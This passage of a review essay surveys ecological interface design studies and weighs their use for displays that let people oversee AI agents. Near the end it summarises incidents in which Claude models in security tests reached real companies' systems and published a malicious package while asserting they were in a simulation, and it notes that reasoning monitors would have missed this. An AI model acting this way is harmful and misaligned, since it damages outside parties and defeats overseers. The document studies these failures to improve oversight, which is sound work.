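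Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente also studied how people managed faults. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* discusses that work with three other studies, published between 1996 and 2001, in which a fault interrupted a running simulation. The studies usually measured how accurately participants diagnosed the fault, and those with ecological displays consistently did better.

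Hajdukiewicz and Vicente accept that this is useful to know, but they have two objections to how researchers had interpreted it. First, participants did not really face the same test, because the effect of a fault in a running simulation depends on what the participant is doing when it happens. A blocked valve on stream A may stop one person's work but go unnoticed by another who is taking all the water from stream B.

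Their second objection is that a better score on trials with an unfamiliar fault doesn't prove that an ecological display gives special help with the unexpected. Suppose people with the ecological display take 6 minutes for a normal trial and 9 minutes for one with an unfamiliar fault, while people with the conventional display take 8 and 12. The ecological group is faster on both, but both groups take 50% longer when there is a fault, so the display would be better only in general. To show special help, researchers have to compare how much each group's performance worsens.

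Ecological displays may have a general advantage. *Application of Ecological Interface Design in NPP Operator Support System* (Anokhin, Ivkin and Dorokhovich, 2017) cites a 2014 reanalysis of three earlier experiments, which found better performance and steadier control with ecological displays under normal conditions.

### When the plant changes speed

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente then designed a disturbance that would be the same for every participant. They recruited 16 engineering students who had taken one to three courses in fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Eight used the conventional display and eight used the ecological one, and the researchers balanced the two groups for cognitive style. Each student ran the plant for about 25 hours over 80 trials. In each trial, the student had 30 minutes to start the plant, bring both temperatures and both outflows to their targets and hold them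 there for five minutes.

The plant behaved normally in nearly all of the first 60 trials. In the last 20 trials, the researchers changed how fast its components responded, by a factor that varied from trial to trial. The responses ranged from ten times faster than usual to ten times slower. The heaters' time constant, a measure of their delay, is normally 15 seconds, so it ranged from 1.5 to 150 seconds.

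The table shows how much each measure changed between the third block of 20 trials and the last.

| Measure | Conventional display | Ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the trial | +43% | +24% |
| Time to first reach all targets | +99% | +93% |
| Time spent oscillating around the targets | +112% | +58% |
| Number of oscillations | −6% | −10% |
| Largest overshoot | +51% | −26% |

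The ecological group completed trials faster even before the change, and the change slowed it significantly less than the other group. This meets the stricter standard set by Hajdukiewicz and Vicente. The benefit came late in each trial. After the change, both groups took about twice as long to first reach the targets, but students with the ecological display then settled the plant more quickly.

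While the plant still behaved normally, the conventional group overshot its targets significantly less than the ecological group. The two groups did not differ reliably on this measure in the last block, so the contrast in the table's bottom row partly reflects their different starting levels.

The researchers also expected the ecological display to help because students would use it to control the mass and energy balances, varying the valve and heater settings as needed, while the conventional group would repeat a fixed recipe of settings. To test this, they measured how much each student's path through a trial varied at two levels of the abstraction hierarchy. At the level of abstract function, six of the eight ecological students were more consistent than the median, compared with two of the eight conventional students. At the level of physical function, the numbers were reversed. Both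 differences are in the expected direction, but with so few students, either could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The students' own instructions for running the plant are better evidence for the theory. After the last block, all eight students in the ecological group described different methods for different plant speeds, while five of the eight in the conventional group described only one.

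Two students with the conventional display adapted well without any balance graphics. They used a shortcut, setting the first heater to the same number as its water demand and the second heater to a third of its demand. This works because the target temperatures never change. If the incoming water is at 10 °C, heating it to 20 °C takes a third of the energy needed to heat it to 40 °C. These students had worked out part of what the ecological display shows, but a plant with more variables might not allow such a shortcut.

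Unlike a leak, the slow heater left the mass and energy balances intact throughout the experiment, and the students had no hidden fault to find. The results show that people adapt their control better with an ecological display, but not that they notice more faults.

### Professional operators in a petrochemical plant

Students operating a plant with two reservoirs may not behave like operators in industry. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) therefore tested professional operators on an industrial petrochemical simulator, where they had to monitor the process, diagnose several types of event and respond to them.

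Jamieson compared the plant's current displays with two ecological displays, one based only on a work domain analysis and one that also included information from a task analysis. Operators with either ecological display completed the trials faster and took fewer control actions than operators with the current displays. But Jamieson reports better fault diagnoses and higher performance scores only for operators whose display included the task information.

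This result casts some doubt on the first premise, that ecological displays improve diagnosis. The combined display may have done better partly because a work domain model describes what must be true of the plant, but not what to do when it isn't. An operator who sees that a balance has failed still has to decide what to check first, and task information could help with that decision. The combined display may also have done better simply because it contained more information.

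The speed gain from the purely ecological display still matters, because Jamieson does not report that operators' diagnoses suffered. An overseer of AI agents might also want both kinds of information, with the balances to show that something is wrong and a short list of checks to help find the cause.

### The Halden experiment

The most realistic test took place at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six crews of licensed nuclear operators on a simulator of a complete 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor plant. The crews came from a working plant identical to the simulated one.

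Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The team had designed ecological displays only for the secondary side of the plant, which includes the turbine and its condensers. The turbine operator runs that side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

Every crew used three displays.

- The **traditional** display put the plant's original wall panels on a computer screen, as diagrams with readings beside the components.
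- The **advanced** display kept those diagrams and added small trend charts and some graphics that combine several readings. Process experts had chosen where to put them.
- The **ecological** display came from a work domain analysis and showed relations such as the mass and energy balances. For the parts of the plant it did not cover, operators used the traditional display.

The alarms, the general layout and the way operators worked the controls were the same in all three conditions. The crews trained for six hours on the first day and one hour on the second. They then worked through three scenarios that day and three the next, with instructions to maintain the original power level and keep the plant safe.

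Three of the six scenarios were procedure-guided, meaning operators could resolve the problem by following the plant's written procedures. The other three were knowledge-based, with unanticipated and unfamiliar disturbances that no procedure could resolve. Each crew used each display once in each type of scenario.

The researchers also divided every scenario into a detection phase and a mitigation phase. The detection phase lasted five to ten minutes and ended just before the first alarm, so operators who noticed a problem in that phase did so from the displays alone. In the mitigation phase, which began with the alarm and usually lasted another 30 to 40 minutes, the crew dealt with the disturbance.

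Before the experiment, process experts worked out the best response to each scenario and turned it into a list of items to score. An expert then watched the operators and gave them 0 to 3 points for each item, based on what they did, what they said, and the state of the plant. The score for a scenario was the average of its item scores. Operators also rated the difficulty of each phase as a measure of workload.

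Lau and colleagues expected the ecological display to give better results overall, and to help most in the knowledge-based scenarios. Operators did score markedly higher with it than with either of the other displays, but only in the detection phase of the knowledge-based scenarios. The differences between displays were negligible in the mitigation phase of those scenarios and in both phases of the procedure-guided scenarios.

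The statistical evidence for this pattern is a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of the display depended on both scenario type and phase (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). If the displays had no such effect, an interaction at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 50. The interaction accounted for 12 per cent of the total variation in scores. Averaged over all conditions, the display made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

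This one success came in the situation that most resembles overseeing an agent. A developer who checks on the blog migration does not have a procedure for every way the copying could go wrong, and often has no alarm either. But the result comes from only 18 detection periods, six with each display. It is also less convincing because Lau and colleagues had not predicted it exactly. They had predicted a simpler effect, that the display's advantage would depend on the type of scenario, and that effect was not significant (p = 0.19).

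Another reason for caution is that Lau and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores for workload to get a purer measure of problem-solving. One item on the workload questionnaire asked about vague displays and missing process information, so the ratings partly measured the displays themselves. Workload also appeared to be lower with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional one. Adjusting for something the display affects can hide part of the display's real effect or distort the comparison, and it is hard to know which happened here.

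Lau and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappeared once the alarm sounded because the mitigation phase involved less problem-solving, with operators spending part of it carrying out plans they had already made. The designers had also kept the traditional way of operating the controls, so the ecological display offered nothing new when operators had to act. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was not set up to test them.

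### What the operators knew

The Halden team also measured situation awareness, which is how well operators understood what the plant was doing and what it would do next. According to Anokhin and colleagues, the team found that ecological displays improved awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios the designers had planned for.

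The awareness results agree well with the performance results but don't independently confirm them. Lau and colleagues state that both come from the same experiment. The performance results also appear in a journal article, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain*. Counting each publication as a separate success would overestimate the evidence, since all of it depends on the same six crews. If those operators happened to suit the display, or the three unfamiliar disturbances happened to be easy to see on it, the results in every paper would be biased in the same way.

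Kwok (2007) draws a more cautious conclusion in a thesis from the same project, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*. The thesis describes tests with six licensed crews from Forsmark 3, a Swedish nuclear plant, using three measures of awareness. Operators had moderate to good awareness with the ecological displays, comparable to their awareness with traditional displays. Kwok expects awareness to improve once operators have enough training and experience.

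The two accounts can both be right, because a benefit confined to unfamiliar scenarios may be too small to show in a general comparison. The operators in Kwok's experiment were new to the ecological displays and still did no worse. An organisation that introduced such a display might therefore avoid a long initial period of poorer awareness, although a few hours in a simulator aren't enough to establish this.

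### Two Russian reactor simulators

Anokhin and colleagues tested an ecological display for the narrower job of controlling the water level in a drum separator of an RBMK, a Soviet-designed boiling-water reactor. This horizontal vessel, about 30 metres long, separates steam for the turbines from water that returns to cool the reactor. Automatic controllers normally hold the level steady, but operators must take over after large disturbances and during parts of start-up.

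The level can be misleading. When it falls, an operator naturally adds feed water, but that water is colder than the contents of the vessel, so the mixture of steam and water shrinks and the level falls further. The operator may then add more water. Once the water has passed through the reactor and heated up, the level rises sharply and may exceed the upper limit. Anokhin and colleagues identified 12 events at three plants in which operators made errors while trying to control the level.

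Their display uses much the same balance graphic as the DURESS display, but here it compares the steam leaving the vessel with the water supplied to it. It also shows the level over the past three minutes and a forecast for the next three. If the forecast crosses a safety limit, a countdown appears.

The team tested the display on full-scope training simulators for the Leningrad and Smolensk nuclear plants. Operators completed tasks faster with the ecological display in 80 per cent of cases, often two or three times faster, and faster with the conventional display in the other 20 per cent. The frequency of errors that triggered the reactor's emergency protection was 0.05 with the ecological display and 0.19 with the conventional one.

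Anokhin and colleagues report a large improvement, but not how many operators took part or how many attempts they made. One error in 20 attempts and four in 21 would give the same two frequencies, and chance could easily produce that difference. Some of the improvement may also come from the forecast. Since the level first moves in the wrong direction, a reliable forecast might prevent many errors even on a conventional display.

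Most of the operators were sceptical of the ecological approach, and the most experienced were the most sceptical. Yet their measured performance in complex situations was better with the new display. Some of their doubts were about using the two kinds of display together. Anokhin and colleagues accept that operators who keep switching between them may confuse the two ways of reading the plant and make errors. They also mention an early trial of an ecological display for a boiling-water reactor, in which a typical comment was that the display would suit trainees but was too crowded to understand easily.

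### What caused the improvements

Training is the easiest explanation to rule out. At Halden, the same operators used all three displays, so no display had a better-trained group. If anything, familiarity should have favoured the traditional display, because its diagrams came from wall panels like those in the operators' own plant. In the DURESS experiment, both groups had the same introduction to the plant and about the same number of hours on it.

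The effects of an ecological display's content are harder to separate from those of its form, because the conventional DURESS display left out the functional information altogether. Students who did better with the ecological display may have benefited from the extra information, its organisation, or the graphics that made it easy to see.

To test whether the graphics mattered, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente ran a second experiment with 16 new participants, who all learnt to use the ecological display. After 60 trials, the researchers began changing the scales on parts of the screen, while the plant behaved as before. For half the participants, they changed the scales of the balance graphics. A vertical line no longer meant that inflow equalled outflow, because the two bars now had different scales. For the other half, they made changes of the same size to the scales of individual components, such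 as valves, and left the balance graphics intact.

Completion times rose by 33 per cent in the group with altered balance graphics and by 14 per cent in the other group. The number of oscillations around the targets rose by 190 per cent and 51 per cent respectively. The participants had evidently been steering by the slope of the line, as the designers intended. Two of the eight people with altered balance graphics were hardly affected, and both reported calculating what they needed instead.

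The experiment shows that people rely on the graphics, but not how much worse they would do without them, because the altered graphics were misleading rather than absent. After 60 trials in which a vertical line meant balance, participants had to ignore a habit that was now wrong. Plain numbers, such as "inflow 10, outflow 7", would not have misled them in this way. Comparing the intact graphics with the same information in numbers would measure the benefit of the graphics more directly.

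Ham and Yoon's 2001 studies, in which university students used a simulated nuclear plant, suggest that the content of ecological displays can help too. Lau and colleagues describe the work as a test of that content, not a complete test of the method, which usually includes graphics that combine several readings. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente count it among the fault studies with results in favour of ecological displays. So the functional information seems to help even when the designer does less with the graphics.

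The Halden results are also evidence that modern graphics alone do not explain the ecological display's advantage. The advanced display had combined graphics and trend charts, but operators scored lower with it than with the ecological display when monitoring for unanticipated events. Lau and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the work domain analysis, which does not require anyone to have anticipated the event. This explanation fits the results, since scores differed between the two displays only when the event was unanticipated. But the displays differed in both content and form, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the work domain analysis.

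The practical lesson for designers of agent oversight displays is to work out the content before the graphics, because a graphic can't show what should balance if nobody has identified it. The DURESS results suggest that good graphics then make the information much easier to use while work is in progress. Graphics may matter less to an overseer who reviews the work after the agent has finished, when there is time to read a number.

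### How much weight the results can bear

These experiments are small. The two DURESS experiments by Hajdukiewicz and Vicente had eight people in each group, and the Halden result depends on six turbine operators. Groups this small can still reveal a large benefit, but the estimate of its size will be unreliable, and finding no difference is only weak evidence that there is none. The negligible differences after the alarm at Halden are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Vicente and Torenvliet make the more general point that "one experiment is always inconclusive" in their review of statistical methods.

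The engineering students in the laboratory studies had no old habits to overcome, and they learnt DURESS on the display the researchers gave them. Professional operators already know their plant, so a new display may add less to their understanding, and they may distrust it. It would therefore be unwise to expect gains in a control room as large as those in the laboratory. Even so, it is encouraging that the Halden operators did better in one important condition after only seven hours of training.

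Another problem is that designers often tested their own work. Vicente helped to invent ecological interface design and was an author of most of the DURESS studies. Jamieson and the Halden and Russian teams each tested displays they had created. Researchers may take more care over their own display than over its rival, or choose faults that their display happens to show well. The Halden experiment was partly protected against this because process experts had developed the advanced display and had fixed the scoring items before the sessions began. But the expert who scored the operators did so while watching them, and could presumably see which display they were using.

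In a wider review, *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, Bennett and Flach (2019) conclude that the method has been "remarkably successful" at improving performance in law-driven work domains, which are governed mainly by physical law, as in process control. Both reviewers advocate the method, and their targeted literature search may have missed unsuccessful trials that were never published. Still, experiments with students and trials with professional operators agree, so the benefit is unlikely to come entirely from enthusiasm for the method. The evidence is strongest for noticing and adapting to the unexpected, weaker for diagnosis, where Jamieson's operators improved only with added task information, and weakest for recovery after an alarm.

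Bennett and Flach write that researchers have largely ignored intent-driven work domains, which are governed mainly by people's purposes and rules. Their example is information retrieval. Moving a blog to a new database is more like information retrieval than like running a boiler, so the success of ecological displays in process plants is weak evidence that they would help the developer.

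## Whether to model the agent or the system it acts on

In the process-plant experiments, the people who used the displays also ran the plant, whereas an overseer supervises an agent that does the work. This complicates the second premise, that analysts can model an agent's work as they would model a plant. An abstraction hierarchy describes a work domain separately from anyone who acts on it, but the overseer wants to know about the agent.

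The work domain stage of cognitive work analysis deliberately leaves out the actors, which are added at later stages. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), which discusses the method as a way to design teams of people and AI systems, points out that this stage makes no assumptions about how many actors there are or whether they are people or machines. A company could therefore switch to a newer agent, or put five on a job instead of one, without changing its model of the blog and the database.

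According to *Work Domain Analysis*, Vicente argued that work domain models should not represent activity, but many examples from Rasmussen and his co-authors seem to represent it.

A model without actors can still help someone learn about an actor. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente used measurements from the plant, rather than anything the students said, to assess how consistently students controlled DURESS. An overseer could study an agent in the same way, through its effects on the database.

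Some work domains contain so much automation that analysts have had to represent it. They have modelled it separately, marked its share of the work on a model of the system it controls, or nested several models inside one another.

### A separate model of the automation

In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed while approaching Amsterdam. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that the crew had no information about how the failure of the left radio altimeter was related to the operation of the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The only indication of the autothrottle's incorrect mode on the displays was the word "RETARD". A display of the aircraft's speed and height could have shown that something was wrong, but the crew also needed to know how the automation worked.

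*On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* (Mazaeva and Bisantz, 2007) models a camera and its automated components as separate systems, each with an abstraction hierarchy. Having both models might help when, for example, a photograph of a running dog comes out blurred. The light that reaches the sensor depends on the size of the lens opening and how long the shutter stays open, so if the area of the opening is halved, the shutter must stay open twice as long to let in the same amount of light. The photographer can work out from a model of the camera that the shutter stayed open too long. A model of the automation also shows that the current mode keeps the opening fixed, so the camera can only get enough light by keeping the shutter open longer.

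Mazaeva and Bisantz compared the hierarchy of the automation with a decision ladder, a more common way to represent automation in cognitive work analysis. A decision ladder is a template for the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it, such as observing, identifying the state of the system, weighing the options and choosing a task. The ladder showed how the camera's automated actions alternated with the user's, while the hierarchy showed which parts of the automation did the controlling and what purposes they served. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that users need the information in the hierarchy, and that an analyst who drew only the ladder would normally miss it.

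An analyst could model much of an AI agent this way. The software around the language model has definite parts, such as tools, logins, a memory and a spending limit, and engineers know how they relate to each other. If the agent's login has expired, for example, it can't write to the database, whatever its plan.

A hierarchy of the agent would have a gap at the language model, where the overseer most needs information, because nobody can yet state the rule by which a language model chooses its next command, as an engineer can for a camera's choice of exposure. The analyst could fill the gap only with the agent's self-report or with findings from mechanistic interpretability, and an ecological display is appealing because it might need neither. A separate model of the agent seems most useful for diagnosing faults in the equipment around the language model.

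### Marking the automation's share of the work

Analysts can also model the controlled system without its automation, then shade the functions that the automation performs. Financial trading is a good example because traders use anything from simple programs to algorithms that trade by themselves.

In a hierarchy of trading, the functional purposes are to make a profit and to obey the law and market rules. The abstract functions include supply and demand, the balance between gains and losses, and the flow of capital, including each trader's spending limit. The generalized functions include buying, selling and planning a strategy. The two lowest levels include exchanges, accounts and orders, with their prices and volumes. The hierarchy stays the same whether a person or a program places the orders.

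The shading differs between two kinds of automated trading. In basket trading, a program prepares a set of orders a few times a day, and the trader decides whether to submit them. The functional purposes and abstract functions remain with the trader. In trend-following trading, an algorithm monitors prices and places orders within milliseconds when the prices meet a preset rule. The shading reaches the top of the hierarchy because the algorithm handles profit-making and balances gains against losses, though the trader remains responsible for ethics and the law.

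An overseer of AI agents needs to see when a program goes from carrying out a person's trade-offs to making some of them itself. In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) describe something similar in a case study of people working with an AI system on highway maintenance. They would use the level of physical form for a tool that supports people's work, but this system operated at higher levels, such as physical function and generalized function, in ways that influenced the organisation's values. They suggest that someone might need to take on a new role confirming the system's schedule.

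Shading leaves the underlying model intact, so the trader can still see the constraints. Suppose the trend-following algorithm responds to a signal with ten orders of 400 to 800 shares each at $50 a share, for a total of $200,000 to $400,000. If the trader's limit is $300,000, a display can show the money committed against the limit after every order, so the trader can see a breach coming without knowing how the algorithm recognises a signal.

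A decision ladder is better than shading for showing how the work changes when something goes wrong, which shading does not show. In normal conditions, the trend-following algorithm performs nearly every step and the trader doesn't have to watch. If buyers and sellers suddenly disappear from the market, the trader has to work out what has happened, check whether the exchange has processed the latest orders, and choose a response. The trader can stop the algorithm but can't change its trading rule while it runs. A basket trader has more ways to recover because the basket trading program does less.

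The analysts who built the trading models did not test a display. They relied on published descriptions, experience at a trading software company and discussions with its staff traders to decide which functions to shade. They had little chance to observe professional traders directly.

A more basic objection is that people and machines may not divide the work in a fixed way. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes a program that sends the nearest ambulance crew with first-aid training to a broken leg and the nearest crew that can perform resuscitation to a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there. The program and the dispatcher have both assigned ambulances, so an analyst could not have shaded that function correctly in advance. An AI agent's work is even harder to shade in advance because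 the agent chooses many of its own steps. A display for overseers would have to shade the hierarchy from records of what the agent did, not from an expected division of work.

In *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, Zhang and Lintern (2024) applied the same layering strategy to driving, and they credit Li and Burns with pioneering it. They first modelled a car that a person drives manually, then one that controls its own speed and steering while the driver supervises, and then one that drives itself under specified conditions. Unlike the trading hierarchy, their starting model includes the driver as a resource that senses, judges and acts, because they wanted to identify what automation would have to replace.

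The driving model makes it easier to see a weakness that the car and driver share. A car that follows its lane automatically and the driver who has to take over from it both need visible lane markings, so heavy rain or snow that hides the markings can cause both to fail. Snow may also have made the road icy, and a driver who has not been steering may not have noticed. An overseer and an agent could similarly share a weakness if both relied on the same tests to decide whether the work had succeeded.

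Zhang and Lintern also mapped six real accidents onto their models, four involving partly automated cars and two involving self-driving test vehicles. In the first four, the car's sensors failed to detect the danger and the driver was not paying attention. The researchers treat this mapping as a way to validate a model, but it is a weak test. They acknowledge that six accidents are too few to support strong generalisations. It is also easier to fit a known accident to a finished model than to foresee one.

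### Control problems nested inside one another

A single hierarchy can become too crowded when the automation is complicated. Amelink found this with the Total Energy Control System, an automatic flight control system that manages an aircraft's energy instead of controlling speed and height separately. The first analysis put so many constraints into one hierarchy that the principles of energy management were hard to find. Merging some functions made those principles clearer but left out other parts of the design.

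Amelink's solution was to give each control problem its own abstraction hierarchy. For a system that controls several small drones from a laptop, the problems were basic flight, flight control, aviating, navigating, a single drone's mission and a joint mission. Each problem took in more of the work domain than the one before.

A drone can photograph the wrong field while staying in the air, holding its height and speed, and reaching every point on its route. The hierarchies for flying and navigation would then show nothing wrong. The error would appear only in the hierarchy for the mission, whose purpose is to photograph a particular field. An AI agent can likewise run every command successfully and still fail to do its job.

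Amelink also studied sailboat racing, where there was no automation to model, and concluded that the crew's performance was part of the work domain. This contradicts the original form of the method, but it makes sense to someone choosing tactics, because how well the crew can handle the boat limits which tactics will work, just as the equipment does.

The sailing case suggests a way around the original difficulty, because the boundary of a work domain depends on whose work it is. For the agent on the blog job, the work domain is the blog and its two databases. For the overseer, it also includes the agent, which is the overseer's means of getting the blog moved. An inner model can leave the agent out, as Vicente wanted, while an outer model can include the agent's permissions, the money it has spent and the controls that stop it. Neither model has to explain how the agent chooses its actions,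 just as a tactician doesn't need a theory of how sailors think to plan around a crew's abilities.

The extra models take more work. Amelink reports that they did not in themselves make the drone system's design less complex, although they helped the designers understand where the complexity came from.

### Two proposals for AI

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) recommends ecological interface design for tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. One of its ideas is to show programmers how a suggestion would affect the rest of the program, not only the place where the new code goes. This fits the method well because those effects are facts about the program and don't depend on who wrote the code.

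Simkute and colleagues also propose showing suggestions at several levels of abstraction, from an outline of the steps to working code. This might make code easier to read, but the outline and the code describe the same procedure in different detail, and neither specifies what the program has to achieve or what must stay true while it runs. They did not build an abstraction hierarchy or test a display, and their examples are mainly tools that make suggestions, not agents that work alone for hours.

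Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, goes further and proposes a hierarchy for agents. The user would see a live map of how the agent has divided the user's goal into subgoals, instead of a progress bar. The proposal keeps the names of four of the five levels but changes what most of them contain.

| Level | Standard contents | Simões-Marques's contents |
|---|---|---|
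| Functional purpose | What the system is for, and limits on how it may get there | The person's high-level intent |
| Abstract function | Laws and priorities | Planning and causal models |
| Generalized function | Processes | Specific tools and actions |
| Physical function | Equipment and its settings | Level omitted |
| Physical form | Location, appearance and layout | Data flows and code |

The functional purpose is close to the standard one, but the levels below it mostly describe the agent's plan and how the agent carries it out. The level of abstract function contains the agent's planning, which the agent can change, whereas in DURESS it contains the laws of conservation of mass and energy, which hold whatever the operator decides.

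Suppose the agent on the blog job wrongly decides that the comments are spam and plans to copy only the posts. The map looks in order because every step on it serves the goal of moving the blog, and the agent completes every step. A model of the blog would include the comments from the start, so the overseer could see that they were missing. If the agent's plan replaces the work domain, the overseer loses the standard for judging that plan. The map also changes whenever the agent revises the plan, and it may depend on self-report, since the agent is the obvious source for its own subgoals.

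A map of the plan could still help an overseer catch misunderstandings early. Simões-Marques wants the agent to present its subgoals for approval before acting on them, and an overseer who remembered the comments could notice the omission then. But the overseer would have to remember the missing constraint, which ecological displays are supposed to make unnecessary.

Simões-Marques also proposes displaying the agent's uncertainty and the lines of reasoning it did not follow, and describes uncertainty displays as a core component of ecological interface design. Uncertainty displays may be useful, but they aren't part of Vicente and Rasmussen's three principles. Simões-Marques reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the map or the uncertainty displays improve oversight.

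*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises current agent systems because their designers built them to present their own processing on their own terms. A map of the agent's goals would be better organised than a long trace, but it would still present the agent's processing on the agent's terms.

### When the agent reaches a different system

An analyst can carefully describe the wrong work domain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the work domain described in the prompt differed from the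 one the model could reach.

A map of the models' goals might not have revealed the problem, because the models were pursuing the task they had been given. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable. In another, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then installed.

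Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the package incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A person looking at a display of the model's reasoning and goals might also have believed it was simulated.

A hierarchy of the fictional network would not have been enough either. It would not have included the real company, so a display based on it might have left out the connection altogether. To avoid this, the designer has to show the model's boundary as a constraint with its own reading. Here, the reading would be the number of connections ending outside the exercise, which should have been zero throughout the tests. Like a balance, this constraint applies regardless of what the agent intends or believes. The count would have to come from the network itself, because the documented configuration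 was wrong.

Nested models would help explain why the boundary mattered. The purpose of the exercise was to retrieve the hidden information, but it sat within a larger test meant to measure the AI model's abilities without harming anyone. Breaking into a real company could serve the first purpose while violating the second, and the people running the test were responsible for both.

None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic judged in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. *Work Domain Analysis* requires analysts to determine the boundaries before they draw the hierarchy, so an analyst following it would at least have asked what was in scope. The answer might still have been wrong, because neither Anthropic nor the partner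 that built the tests knew about the open connection.

The first account also accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own claims based on what the models said had been too strong. When its researchers reran parts of the package incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It took months of investigation to learn this much about what the models believed, but an overseer with a reliable count of outside connections could have stopped the run without knowing.

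## Constraints set by physical law, by software and by people's intentions

A second difficulty with the premise that analysts can model an agent's work is that most of the constraints an agent must respect on the blog job are not physical laws. The mass and energy balances in DURESS hold regardless of what people know or intend. No such law conserves the comments in a database, so one can simply be deleted, and the owner can decide tomorrow that the comment doesn't matter.

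### From power stations to websites

Law-driven and intent-driven work domains correspond to what Rasmussen called causal and intentional systems. One can predict a causal system's behaviour from the laws of nature and an intentional system's behaviour from people's purposes.

The distinction matters because a display of constraints has to be based on some regularity. In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) trace regularity to laws of nature, human intentions, and formal rules like those of a puzzle. They group complex computer programs with human intentions, although computers obey physics, because working out a program's behaviour from its internal causes is usually impractical. People instead predict the behaviour from the program's purpose and limits.

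Many work domains fall between the extremes. *Work Domain Analysis* sets out five categories from Rasmussen's work. Process plants are at one end, with the designers' aims built into the controls. In mechanised factories, the laws of nature govern the machines, and schedules and rules of conduct govern the staff. Hospitals and offices depend mostly on policy, law and custom. In universities, individuals pursue their own objectives within those of the institution. Public websites are at the other end, because each user decides the system's purpose while using it. An analyst can model such a site only in very general terms, if at all.

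The blog job fits different categories depending on how the analyst views the blog. *Work Domain Analysis* points out that a house has mainly causal constraints if the analyst treats it as shelter, and mainly intentional ones if the analyst treats it as a place for a family to live well. Similarly, a blog has fairly strict constraints as a set of stored records, but much looser ones as a place where readers talk to each other. Citing a 1999 paper by Hajdukiewicz, Burns, Vicente and Eggleston, *Work Domain Analysis* advises analysts to place a system on the range from causal to intentional before modelling it, because its position indicates what kinds of constraint to look for.

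### Ambulances and a frigate

Wong (1997), in *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains*, applied the abstraction hierarchy to ambulance dispatch. Wong placed two priorities below the goal of sending ambulances to emergencies: dispatching within three minutes of a call, and disrupting other work as little as possible. The second priority means dispatchers should avoid diverting an ambulance that already has a job or leaving a region without cover. The lower levels contained processes such as call-taking and planning, smaller functions such as finding the nearest free ambulance, and objects such as stations and jobs.

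Wong then worked through a major incident using the hierarchy and concluded that it gave "very little guidance". After a train derailment, a dispatcher needs to know which ambulances are available and where they are. Unlike valves, ambulances move around, and the emergency happens outside the dispatch office. Wong proposed a map showing where each vehicle is and what it is doing, together with the limits people have imposed on the terrain. Army commanders already draw such limits, for example a defence line that the enemy must not breach.

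Wong asked whether the hierarchy was drawn incorrectly. It probably was, because much of it described what a dispatcher does, such as recording a call and assessing a need, instead of the ambulances, roads and patients. Drawing intentions on a map is a more useful idea. No physical law stops a unit from crossing a boundary, but once a commander has drawn one, anyone can see whether a unit has crossed it.

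In *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control*, Chalmers, Burns and Bryant (2001) set a wider boundary for their year-long study of a Canadian frigate. They built connected models of the ship, the natural environment, and any outside ship, aircraft or missile that might affect the mission. They also separated hard constraints, which cannot be broken, from soft constraints, which can be but probably shouldn't be. Fuel is a hard constraint on how far the frigate can sail. Rules on the use of force, called rules of engagement, are a soft constraint on weapons, because the weapons can still fire when the rules forbid it. They put both kinds of constraint in one hierarchy, with the balance of energy at the same level as the balance between success and risk.

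The analysis produced 132 requirements for what displays should show. The ship's sensors already supplied most of the information for the lowest levels, but the higher levels would need models or calculations. For example, sensors can measure an approaching aircraft's location, but its mission has to be inferred. Chalmers and colleagues do not report testing a display with users.

Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared independently developed models of two command-and-control settings and found similar content. This is some evidence that analysts agree about work like this, although they may agree that priorities belong in a model and still disagree about what the priorities are.

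### A display tested with army officers

*Raptor* (Hall, 2009) tested an ecological display for commanding a battalion-sized force. The display showed a map, a timeline, each unit's resources and the ratio between the opposing forces. The comparison display, based on an existing US Army interface, had a similar map but gave most of the figures in written reports.

Hall recruited volunteers at the Naval Postgraduate School, randomly assigned each to one display, and trained them until they scored 100 per cent on a test of how to use it. The volunteers then commanded two simulated 25-minute operations, a desert attack and a raid on a town. The simulation paused three times in each operation while they reported on the situation. They also had to report important events as they happened, choose among three prepared plans and rate their workload.
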